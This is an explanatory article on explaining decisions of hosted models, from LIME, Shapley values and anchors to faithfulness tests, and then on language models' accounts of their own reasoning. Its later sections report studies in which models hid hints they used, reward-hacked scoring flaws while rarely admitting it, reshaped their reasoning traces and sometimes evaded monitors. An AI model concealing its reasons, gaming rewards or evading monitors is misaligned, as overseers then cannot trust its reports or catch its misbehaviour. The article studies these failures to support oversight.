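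The algorithm builds rules by adding one condition at a time. At each stage, it keeps the most promising candidates and uses its queries to compare those whose precision is hardest to tell apart, so the number of queries varies from case to case. Explanations in the 2018 paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes to generate.

One of the paper's tests used records from Lending Club, a loan website. A credit score of 649 or below was enough for one model to predict a bad loan. Simulated users who applied anchors to new cases were right between 97% and nearly 100% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for those who applied LIME explanations to every case. However, the anchors covered only 17% to 29% of cases on average. Results were more mixed in a study with 26 students. On a task about people's incomes, students who had seen one anchor were right in all the predictions they chose to make,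 compared with 68% for students who had seen one LIME explanation. But the anchor group answered less than half as often. After a second explanation, the LIME group was slightly more accurate than the anchor group.

Anchors are least helpful for close decisions. For one person near the model's dividing line, the rule needed nine conditions, including country, race and occupation, so it applied to hardly anyone else. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method has to divide continuous features such as age into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds. If one band ran from 50 to 65, the lender would not find the cut-off at 60.

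*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a local explanation as a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. An anchor specifies both the region and the rule. LIME and gradient methods imply a region without stating its boundary. Shapley values do not fit the description because it is unclear what region they cover or what rule they provide.

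### What a client can run alone

| Method | What the user supplies | What comes out | Typical number of queries | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Input, distance, neighbourhood size, number of features | A short list of weighted features | Often thousands | No |
| Exact Shapley values | Input, reference data | A signed number for each feature | Up to 2^d per reference input | No |
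| Kernel SHAP | Input, reference data, size of sample | Estimates of the Shapley values | As many as the user can afford | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Input, one reference input | A signed number for each feature | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Yes, or many extra queries |
| Counterfactual search | Input, desired output, distance, permitted changes | An altered input | From d upwards for yes/no features | No, but they speed up the search |
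| Anchors | Input, source of altered inputs, precision | A rule with its precision and coverage | Varies with the case | No |

A lender with query access can therefore run most of these methods without the provider's cooperation. But f in the formulas stands for whatever answers the queries. For a hosted model, that is the whole service, including any filters and routing.

Suppose the provider places a filter in front of the credit model that rejects everyone without savings. The lender compares the refused applicant with someone who has a high income, savings and is under 60. Either her age or her lack of savings is now enough for a refusal, so each receives −1/2, whereas age received −1 without the filter. The new figures are exact for the service, although the model has not changed. A lender who wants to know why applicants fail should include the filter, but one who wants to know whether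 the model ignores savings will get the wrong answer. Similarly, if requests are routed to two different models while an explanation is being computed, the explanation describes a mixture of them.

A method that works in principle can be too slow or expensive to use on a hosted model. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME with 5,000 samples in under three seconds on a laptop, with the model on the same machine. If a provider allowed 60 requests a minute and charged one cent for each, the same run would take 83 minutes and cost $50. Explaining 100 refusals would take nearly six days. The provider might also update the model during a run, and the explanation would then mix two versions.

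Many services give different answers to the same request. If the credit service reversed one decision in ten at random, a lender testing 100 irrelevant features one at a time would expect to find about ten false counterfactuals. Repeating each query helps, but a precise estimate takes many queries. If the service approves an application half the time, 100 repetitions still leave a standard error of five percentage points in the estimated approval rate. LIME and Kernel SHAP reduce the effect of this randomness by averaging over many queries, although small attributions may still be noise.

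All the query-based methods also create inputs that no real person would submit. Combining one applicant's age with another's career can produce a 25-year-old with 40 years of work experience. The training data doesn't determine how the model should treat such an applicant, and a validation check may reject the form before the model receives it. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such combinations distort Shapley values. The lender can reduce the problem by changing related features together, but then it can't separate their effects.

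The large cloud platforms have offered some of these methods as products. By 2024, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify computed attributions with a version of Kernel SHAP, and Google's Vertex AI offered sampled Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. These tools serve customers who deploy their own models on the platform. In the loan example, the provider would be that customer and would choose the reference data. The lender would receive only the results.

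### Language models

The same methods apply to text once the tester has decided what counts as a feature and how to remove one. LIME deletes words. Anchors replaces them with others of the same grammatical type, so that the sentence still reads naturally. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, the words "not" and "bad" together anchor a positive prediction for the review "This movie is not bad". Scoring each word separately could easily misrepresent their combined effect. Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase of the sentence as another possible reference for text. Integrated Gradients works on the numbers that represent each word inside the model, so a client can't use it on a hosted language model.

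A language model that writes free text poses a further problem, because attribution methods explain a number. Sarpong and Commey's survey assumes a model that returns one, such as the score for a particular class. If a client asks a language model to assess a loan application, the client can use the probability of the word "refuse" if the provider supplies token probabilities. Otherwise, the client can ask repeatedly and count the refusals. For a long answer, the client could measure how likely the model is to write the same answer after a change to the prompt. This requires a service that reports probabilities for text the client chooses, not only for text the model has just written. With query access alone, the client can compare the meaning of the old and new answers, but the result then depends on the comparison tool.

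Long prompts also have far too many words to compute exact Shapley values for each one. A client can instead treat whole paragraphs as features, as LIME does with patches of an image. Ten paragraphs make 1,024 combinations, each needing its own request. At the 1,186 output tokens per request in OpenAI's sample usage record, one explanation would take about 1.2 million output tokens. It would identify which paragraph mattered but not which sentence. Each altered prompt would also set off a new reasoning trace, so the attributions would describe how the service responds to changes in the prompt, not the reasoning behind the client's original answer.

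## Why an explanation can differ from what the model does

A lender can run LIME or compute Shapley values correctly and still misunderstand the model. An explanation is much shorter than the model it describes, so someone has to decide what to leave out, and readers can easily take the result to mean more than it does.

An explanation can be plausible to a reader without being faithful to what the model computes or does. For example, "The model refused her because she has no savings" is plausible but false of the credit model. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. "The model filed this post under atheism because it contains the word 'Posting'" sounds absurd, but it was true of the newsgroup classifier that LIME helped to debug.

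An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce the scores without working as COMPAS does. A client with query access is better able to check which inputs a model uses than someone who has only real people's scores, because the client can change one input and hold the others fixed.

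Nobody has a list of correct explanations for a real model, so researchers measure faithfulness indirectly. They change the model and see whether the explanation changes, change the input and see whether the output responds as the explanation implies, or build a model whose rule they already know and see whether the explanation matches it.

### Randomising the model

Saliency maps are attributions for images. They mark the pixels that counted towards a classification, and for years researchers judged them largely by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that do not depend on appearance. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a second network on the same images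 with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels. A map that reflects what the network learned should change greatly in both tests.

Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to mark regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with GradCAM. In both cases the maps hardly changed however much of the network was random, and they looked very like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The signs of its attributions lost any relation to the original ones almost at once, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, so someone comparing the pictures by eye could have missed the change.

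These results changed how researchers judge saliency maps, but the tests detect only one gross defect, which is a map that doesn't change when the model's weights do. A method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because changing the weights would change the numbers. The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

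Bordt and colleagues found a similar problem in data other than images. They trained one classifier on 30 measurements of breast tumour cells and another of the same type on random labels. The first was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

A client can't run any of these tests on a hosted model, because they require access to the weights or the training process. The tests also evaluate a method as a whole, so a pass is little evidence about any single explanation the method produces.

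### Deleting features

Deletion tests need only queries. If an explanation names certain features, the tester replaces them and sees whether the output changes. Let s be the model's score for the output in question, x the input and R the set of features the explanation names. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R replaced),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with everything except R replaced).

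An explanation is better when its comprehensiveness is high, which means the output depended on the named features, and its sufficiency is low, which means those features were enough to produce the output.

Suppose the credit model refuses a man who is over 60 and has a low income, and the explanation is "because he is over 60". The score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and the replacement values come from an approved applicant. If the lender replaces his age, the model still refuses him because of his income, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible result here. If the lender keeps his age and replaces everything else, the model also refuses him, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible result. Both results are correct, because his age was enough for a refusal but his low income would have led to one anyway.

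Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such conflicts are general. They compare these two measures with a third, infidelity, which checks the changes an attribution predicts against the changes that occur. Any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The researchers then write eight published measures in a common form and find that they differ in the altered inputs they use, what counts as success, and how they combine the results.

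Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight measures of faithfulness do not all measure the same quantity. If the explanation for a refusal is just the word "age", it could mean that the refusal depended on age or that age alone was enough for it, and a tester has to settle which before calling the explanation true or false. Their analysis covers feature attributions and lists of selected features, so it may not extend to counterfactuals. For the explanations it does cover, a lender learns little from a provider's high "faithfulness score" unless the provider also names the measure.

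When a test scores explanations by deleting parts of the input, the value that replaces those parts matters as much as the measure. For images, a deletion test replaces pixels from the most important to the least and tracks how fast the model's score falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) applied the deletion test to more than 15 attribution methods, using one image classifier and over 2,000 images, and found that the ranking of the methods changed greatly when they varied only the replacement for the deleted pixels. They also proved that the ranking depends on the replacement even for linear models. If the replacement is zero, Integrated Gradients is among the methods with the best possible deletion score, and if the replacement adds random noise, plain gradients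 are best.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images so heavily altered that they no longer resembled the classifier's training images. None of the replacements that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information in a region and left a natural-looking image. The classifier even made confident predictions for many images made up entirely of replacement values.

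*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two explanations of one image, one of which also highlights features the model clearly did not use. That explanation scored slightly higher on insertion (0.986 against 0.981) and the same on deletion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a method that optimises insertion and deletion scores directly, and evaluates it with two kinds of replacement because the scores are so sensitive to that choice. When a method is designed to optimise a score, a high score is weaker evidence that its explanations are true. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat such scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, which seems about right.

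Explanations in words are even harder to test. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which generates descriptions of what an image classifier relied on, acknowledges that its main measures check whether the meaning fits, not whether the classifier used the evidence described. Masking the part of the image that a phrase refers to helps only partly, because it can't separate "cat body" from "striped pattern" when both cover the same pixels.

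### Models with known rules

A tester who builds the model knows its rule and can check explanations against it. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of small neural networks for this purpose, each built by hand to show one kind of behaviour. In one, a feature can cancel the effect of another, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a patient's normal temperature uninformative. In another, a value of zero carries meaning, as a heart rate of zero does. Others follow simple logical rules, including "A and B", the form of the credit model's rule.

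Lee and colleagues set the weights by hand because a trained network may not follow the rule that generated its training data. If an attribution then disagreed with that rule, the tester wouldn't know whether the method or the network was at fault. Their tests also found an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library, so a lender that plans to compute its own explanations has a reason to try its software first on a model whose workings are already known.

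Knowing a model's full rule doesn't always settle which attribution is right. The credit model's rule can be stated in one sentence, yet its Shapley values change with the reference applicant. A benchmark therefore needs a convention for what counts as correct before it can be used to score attributions. Even then, a method that does well on a network with a handful of inputs may do badly on a large one.

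*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one known edit to test whether SHAP can identify the features inside a language model that correspond to the edit. The score is the probability that SHAP ranks a feature affected by the edit above one that is not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.792 when the edit inserted words, but only 0.520 when it removed them. The signal SHAP was explaining moved in the expected direction in only 70% to 77% of pairs, which may account for some of the failure. Still, a method that performs well on one kind of edit and near chance on another is hard to rely on when nobody knows which kind of case they are dealing with.

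### A limit on what attributions can tell

The tests so far show that methods sometimes fail. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large group of methods cannot reliably show what happens to the output if one feature changes a little and the rest stay the same. Users often want to know this, for example when an applicant wonders whether a higher income would help her.

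The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the reference data.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and its own reference values.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary over a range around its actual value, and that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The model must come from a class rich enough to include functions that behave in any given way near the input and consist of simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

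A case with one feature shows why the result holds. Suppose a credit score depends only on income, the applicant earns $50,000, and the reference applicant earns $20,000. Model A gives 0.3 at $20,000 and rises steadily, passing 0.5 at $50,000. Model B also gives 0.3 at $20,000, but climbs to 0.55 at $45,000, then falls to 0.5 at $50,000 and 0.45 at $55,000. By completeness, the attribution for income is the difference between the two applicants' scores, which is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 under both models. The attribution is correct for both, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a small raise would increase her score, as under model A, or lower it, as under model B.

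Now take any rule for turning an attribution into an answer of "rises" or "falls". Let p be the lowest probability that the rule is right among all models whose output rises near the input, and q the lowest probability that it is right among all models whose output falls. The theorem says that

p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives p = q = 1/2, which already reaches this limit. The proof generalises the income example. For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by adjusting the output far from the input to produce the required total. The same argument applies to whether a feature matters at all. In a study of clinical trials that they cite, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the result. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow.

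Although p and q are worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived examples like model B. First, they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time for a simple family of one-feature models with a randomly chosen coefficient. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approvals, and varied each feature to record how the output actually changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed form of gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

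The theorem has several exceptions. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients answer the question correctly for sufficiently small changes. Neither of these exceptions helps a client who can't see whether the model is linear and can't compute gradients. Querying the model directly also works. For models whose output cannot change faster than a known rate, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether small changes to ten features matter, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms. The yes/no credit model is also an exception because each of its inputs takes only two values, but the theorem would generally cover a real model that uses income in dollars and age in years.

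The theorem also does not invalidate what an attribution shows about the difference from the reference data, but most readers want to know something else.

### Many explanations of one decision

Bordt and colleagues make a broader argument that also covers counterfactuals. An explanation algorithm can use only the model's inputs and outputs and, for some methods, a set of data. From these it can calculate many quantities, such as the slope of the output near the applicant, the difference from other applicants, or the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Each method presents one quantity as the explanation, but for a complicated model, no mathematical fact makes any of them the true reason. Researchers can rule out methods that ignore the model altogether, but none of the reasonable methods that remain is uniquely correct. An explanation can also name only features recorded in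 the data. If smoking caused a disease and the data record only age and blood pressure, the explanation may name age.

In one simulation on a small public dataset, a model predicted from 12 features whether a person earned over $50,000 a year, and was right 87% of the time. Four methods explained the same prediction for the same person: two versions of SHAP, LIME, and an attribution derived from counterfactuals. The explanations differed markedly. One version of SHAP gave a large role to age, while the counterfactual method ranked capital gains first.

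Explanations also changed when the method stayed the same but the model changed. On a set of diabetes records, a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) made the same prediction 94% of the time. Their SHAP attributions could still be quite different for a patient who received the same prediction from both. Models that make the same predictions for real patients may make different ones for the artificial patients that SHAP creates.

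Bordt and colleagues tested counterfactuals on the German Credit dataset, which describes borrowers by 20 features. Under a common type of model, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals. Fewer than half of those that worked for a typical person also worked under a logistic regression, a simpler model that made the same decision about that person. If a provider explained a refusal using a newer version of its model, much of the advice could be useless to the applicant even though both versions refused her. On the breast tumour data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with similar accuracy had none.

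The simulations show that strong disagreement between methods is easy to find on ordinary problems with ordinary settings, but not how often it occurs. Most of the examples concern a single person, and the paper's other plots show cases where SHAP and LIME largely agree.

These methods do not contradict each other, because each answers a different question. All 100 counterfactuals for a borrower may be true at the same time. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things, but they object that the provider decides which question to answer.

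### Choosing a flattering explanation

Suppose a provider does not want an explanation to mention age. It can compute 100 candidate explanations, using four methods with five settings each and five sets of reference data, and send the lender the one it likes best. If it picks a Shapley calculation that compares the applicant only with people over 60, age receives a score of exactly zero. The lender could ask for the settings and repeat the calculation, but this would not protect it, because the arithmetic is correct and would give the same zero.

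A provider can usually make its choice of reference data sound reasonable. In another simulation, Bordt and colleagues built a dataset of two groups, which could represent men and women applying for credit. When they compared a member of one group with everyone, SHAP gave most of the weight to one feature. When they compared the same person only with her own group, SHAP gave almost all of the weight to the other feature. A provider could defend the first comparison as complete and the second as comparing like with like.

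The provider can leave out counterfactuals that mention anything sensitive. If several models are equally accurate, it can also deploy the one whose explanations cause the least trouble. If the lender asks for proof of faithfulness, the provider can pick the measure and the replacement value that favour its method. Researchers have also shown that explanations can be deliberately manipulated, but a provider with this much legitimate choice may not need to manipulate them.

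### Models that explain themselves

Rudin recommends that high-stakes decisions use models people can read, rather than opaque models with explanations added. These include short lists of rules and points systems with few enough entries that a person can follow how they combine. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does.

Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a model "must be wrong" somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. This is a strong argument against explanations meant to stand in for a whole model, but a weaker one against narrow explanations. For example, "The model would have approved the applicant if she had been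 under 60" covers one person and one change, and it can be exactly true.

Her other main point is that opaque models are often no more accurate than ones people can understand. She reports that COMPAS is no more accurate than a list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and if staff mistype 1% of them, over half of all questionnaires contain an error. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Understandable results revealed problems in the data, and fixing those problems led to significant improvements.

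A readable model also lets a client check a hosted service, an advantage Rudin does not list. If the provider publishes the rule "approve if income is high and age is under 60", a lender can apply it to every application and compare the results with what the service returns. Any mismatch shows that the service is not following the rule. The lender no longer has to trust the provider about the reason for a decision or about which model is running. But a lender that can apply the rule itself has little need of the provider, and Rudin sees this as the main obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if its customers could make the predictions themselves, and she sees no remedy except policy.

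The figures in Bordt and colleagues' supplement suggest that readable models are only slightly less accurate than complex ones on this kind of data. On German Credit, logistic regression was right 74% of the time and the more complex model 76%. On the diabetes records, the figures were 71% and 74%. Gaps this small on small datasets may be partly chance, and they are consistent with Rudin's claim that the choice of algorithm matters little when the inputs are meaningful columns in a table. A large lender might still care about two percentage points, since each point represents many loans.

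A more serious reply is that some tasks have no readable model to choose. Rudin's claim about accuracy is mostly about structured data. She grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where she hopes to build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. For language tasks, no model that a person can read through performs nearly as well as the large language models that providers now host. A lender that uses one to assess letters from applicants can't replace it with three rules. It can have the language model extract facts from the letters and a readable rule make the decision, which opens the rule to inspection but still leaves no way to inspect how the model reads the letters.

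Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but they know of no research that tests this when the provider is an adversary. The provider still chooses the training data and the features, and it might, for example, use a postcode in place of a feature it is not allowed to use.

### Fixing the method in advance

To stop the provider from trying 100 versions of an explanation and sending the best, the parties can agree on how explanations will be produced before there are any results. A contract could name the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the software version, even if other choices would be equally correct.

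US lending shows that this is both needed and feasible. Lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, but according to Shanklin and colleagues the rules do not require any single method of selecting them. The official guidance gives two examples, which can yield different reasons. One compares the applicant with the average of those who scored at or just above the passing mark, and the other with the average of all applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a more definite procedure, which groups related features, compares the applicant with one approved reference profile using Shapley values, and reports the groups that contributed most.

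Agreeing on a method does not ensure that it answers the lender's question. If a contract fixed the comparison with applicants over 60, the provider would report zero for age every time and still comply fully. The lender therefore needs to help choose the method, starting from what it wants to know. A comparison with approved applicants makes sense if the lender wants to know why the model refused someone. If it wants to know whether a small raise would help the applicant, it should specify a direct test of income instead, because the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to an agreed Shapley calculation as much as to any other.

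Such a contract also leaves the provider free to build and choose the model it deploys. If the provider knows in advance how the lender will explain each decision, it can take that into account when choosing among several equally accurate models.

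## Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

A language model can write an explanation of its own output, so the client doesn't have to agree on a method or choose reference data. Suppose the lender also rents a language model to read applicants' letters. One applicant writes that she has recently retired and describes how she will repay the loan. The model recommends a refusal, and when the lender asks why, it replies that her repayment plan is vague. Even if that describes the letter fairly, the lender doesn't know whether the explanation is faithful, because the model might have accepted the same plan from someone still working.

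### What the client receives

When a user asks a model "why did you say that?", the model generates an explanation from the conversation so far, as it generates any other text. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation describes the computation behind its earlier answer.

The model may not have its earlier reasoning available when the client asks. According to OpenAI's documentation, models released before GPT-5.6 do not by default carry reasoning from earlier turns into the next response. Anthropic's older models likewise lose it once the client sends a new message. Newer models from both companies can keep it if the client returns the encrypted reasoning with the rest of the conversation or, with OpenAI, continues a conversation that the company has stored. On the latest models, editing an earlier message can make the service reject the request or discard the reasoning. If the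 lender saves only the letter and the recommendation and asks for a reason a week later, the model has only those to work from and will write a reason that fits both.

A reasoning trace is better evidence than an explanation written after the answer, because the model writes the trace first and each word of the answer can depend on it. However, the answer may not actually depend on the trace, and the trace may leave out other things that influenced the answer.

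Clients who use a model as an agent, to carry out a task with software tools, may also receive progress updates. Several of Anthropic's recent models can write an update before using a tool, for example that they have found a bug and are about to edit a file. Anthropic describes these updates as notes for the person watching, separate from the model's reasoning. The client normally receives a summary of each update in a sentence or two.

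### What the summary step removes

The large providers withhold the raw trace and offer a summary, and their documentation gives few details of what the summary omits. Anthropic's summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the reasoning, but its documentation does not explain how the summarising model selects them. Anthropic also returns some passages only in encrypted form, for safety reasons. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, a summary may be missing when a request needed little reasoning or the reasoning involved images. OpenAI offers summaries at different levels of detail, depending on the model, and may require an organisation to verify its identity before using them.

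A summary of a model's reasoning can be worded so that it doesn't look like a summary. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample summary, written in the first person, for the question "What is the capital of France?" It describes the question as straightforward, mentions the possibility of adding a hint of Paris's history, art and culture, and ends with a decision to answer directly. A summariser wrote this from reasoning the client never sees. A loan officer who reads "I was concerned about the repayment plan" in such a summary could easily take it for the original model's own words.

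Providers also have commercial and security reasons to leave details out of reasoning summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that traces can contain information missing from the final answer, which makes them valuable for training another model to copy the first. OpenAI tested automated attempts to recover reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier prompt. On average, 54.0% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its initial defences, but only 0.2% succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stronger ones. A summary detailed enough for the lender to check the model's reasons would also be more useful to someone copying the model, so the provider has a reason to limit detail even if it has nothing to hide from the lender.

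For the client, the summary step adds a second place where a reason can disappear. Let m be the share of traces that mention some factor and k the share of summaries that keep the mention. The client then sees the factor in

m × k

of cases. If the model mentions retirement in 40% of the traces where it mattered and the summariser keeps half of those mentions, the lender sees it in 20% of summaries. The lender would see the same 20% if the model mentioned retirement half as often and the summariser kept every mention.

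### Planting a hint

Researchers who want to know whether a trace is faithful face the usual problem that nobody has a list of the true reasons for a model's answers. They get around it by supplying a reason themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
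4. Check whether the model mentions the hint in its explanation.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which predate today's reasoning models but could write out steps when prompted. In one test, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. The hints lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks, and the models wrote explanations to fit the wrong answers. For example, when asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence about sport, a model normally answered yes and explained that this was part of soccer. When every example had the answer A, and A meant implausible, it answered no and explained that the phrase was not common in soccer. Of 426 explanations that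 supported a hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint.

The same paper tested social bias, which is closer to the lender's concern. The researchers described two people and gave weak evidence against one of them, then swapped the evidence so that it counted against the other. In both versions, the models often chose the person who fitted a stereotype. Their explanations cited the evidence when it supported that choice and discounted it when it did not. Each explanation looked reasonable alone, so the bias was visible only when the two were compared.

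Anthropic repeated the experiment on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a user's suggestion. Others gave the model an answer it should not have had, for example after telling it that it had gained unauthorised access to the system.

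A model sometimes changes its answer for no reason connected with the hint, and the researchers corrected for this. Let n be the number of options, p the rate at which the model switches to the hinted option, and q the rate at which it switches to some other option. If random switches spread evenly over the options, about q/(n − 2) of all cases are random switches that happen to land on the hint. The share of switches that the hint really caused is then

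α = 1 − q / [(n − 2) × p].

If there are four options, p = 40% and q = 8%, then α = 90%. If the model mentions the hint in 27% of its switches to the hinted answer, the corrected rate is 27% ÷ 90% = 30%.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the hint about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Their reasoning was longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it (about 2,060 tokens against 1,440 for Claude), so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other.

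In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where a scoring flaw let them earn a reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their reasoning traces.

These results are good evidence that a trace can leave out something that changed the answer. Even a trace that acknowledges one influence can leave out another. The results don't show that the steps in a trace are usually false, or that models omit three-quarters of all their reasons. The hints were short and needed no working out, and the questions came from standard tests. But the applicant's retirement is much like one of these hints, since it takes up only a few words of her letter and the model can act on it without mentioning it.

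### When the written steps do the work

Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing out intermediate results. Similarly, a person can add two small numbers in her head but needs paper to multiply two long ones, and her written work then shows much of how she did it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that in such tasks the trace works as the model's memory, so an observer can read at least part of the computation. Gizmodo notes that its authors, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, called this a valuable but "fragile" way of watching AI agents.

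*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes traces that rationalise an answer from traces that compute it. The researchers repeated earlier experiments that gave models hints about the answer, but made the hints harder, so that the model had to work something out before it could use them. For instance, a tester could replace "the answer is C" with a calculation whose result identifies C. The models' traces then showed that they had used the hints. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a clue took real reasoning to use, the trace nearly always contained enough for a reader to detect that the model had used it.

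This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from the hint experiments that traces are worthless, but it is less reassuring for the lender. Emmons and colleagues are mainly concerned with a model that plans serious harm, which they expect to take many steps. A model can count an applicant's retirement against her without any planning, and Emmons and colleagues accept that rationalisation remains a problem when someone audits a model for bias.

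A tester can check directly whether a written step matters by changing it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then let the model continue to an answer. The answer changed often on some tasks, which suggests the model was using its written steps, but hardly changed on others. The lender can't run this test on the large providers' services. Anthropic's, for example, requires the client to return the reasoning unchanged, and if the service sent the reasoning with an empty text field, it ignores anything the client writes there.

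*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, tests whether traces become less informative as developers train models further. Some of the tests are a more general form of hint experiment, in which the researchers change something in the model's situation and check whether a second model can tell from the trace that the change affected the behaviour. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability on average in the two large training runs they followed, but there were declines in some cases. On difficult science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, monitorability fell as training went on because the model no longer needed to work through the steps and wrote shorter traces.

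### OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace and better able to control what it wrote there.

*Monitorability* here is narrower than faithfulness. The model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes it as the extent to which the trace contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. A trace can give a monitor enough of a sign to raise an alarm without fully or accurately explaining why the model did something. It could therefore score well on monitorability and still not help a lender who wants to know whether retirement counted against an applicant.

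OpenAI tested Astra both with and without an incentive to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's card as reporting significantly lower monitorability for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol across most output lengths. Astra is therefore unlikely to have scored lower only because it wrote less.

The tests of control used more than 13,000 tasks in which OpenAI told the model to alter its written reasoning in some way. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these rates of compliance:

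| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI regards a high rate as undesirable, because a trace that the model can reshape on request is weaker evidence of what the model computed. It also matters to a client because the provider writes the system prompt, which the client can't see, and could use it to tell such a model to leave certain topics out of its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when testers tell it to.

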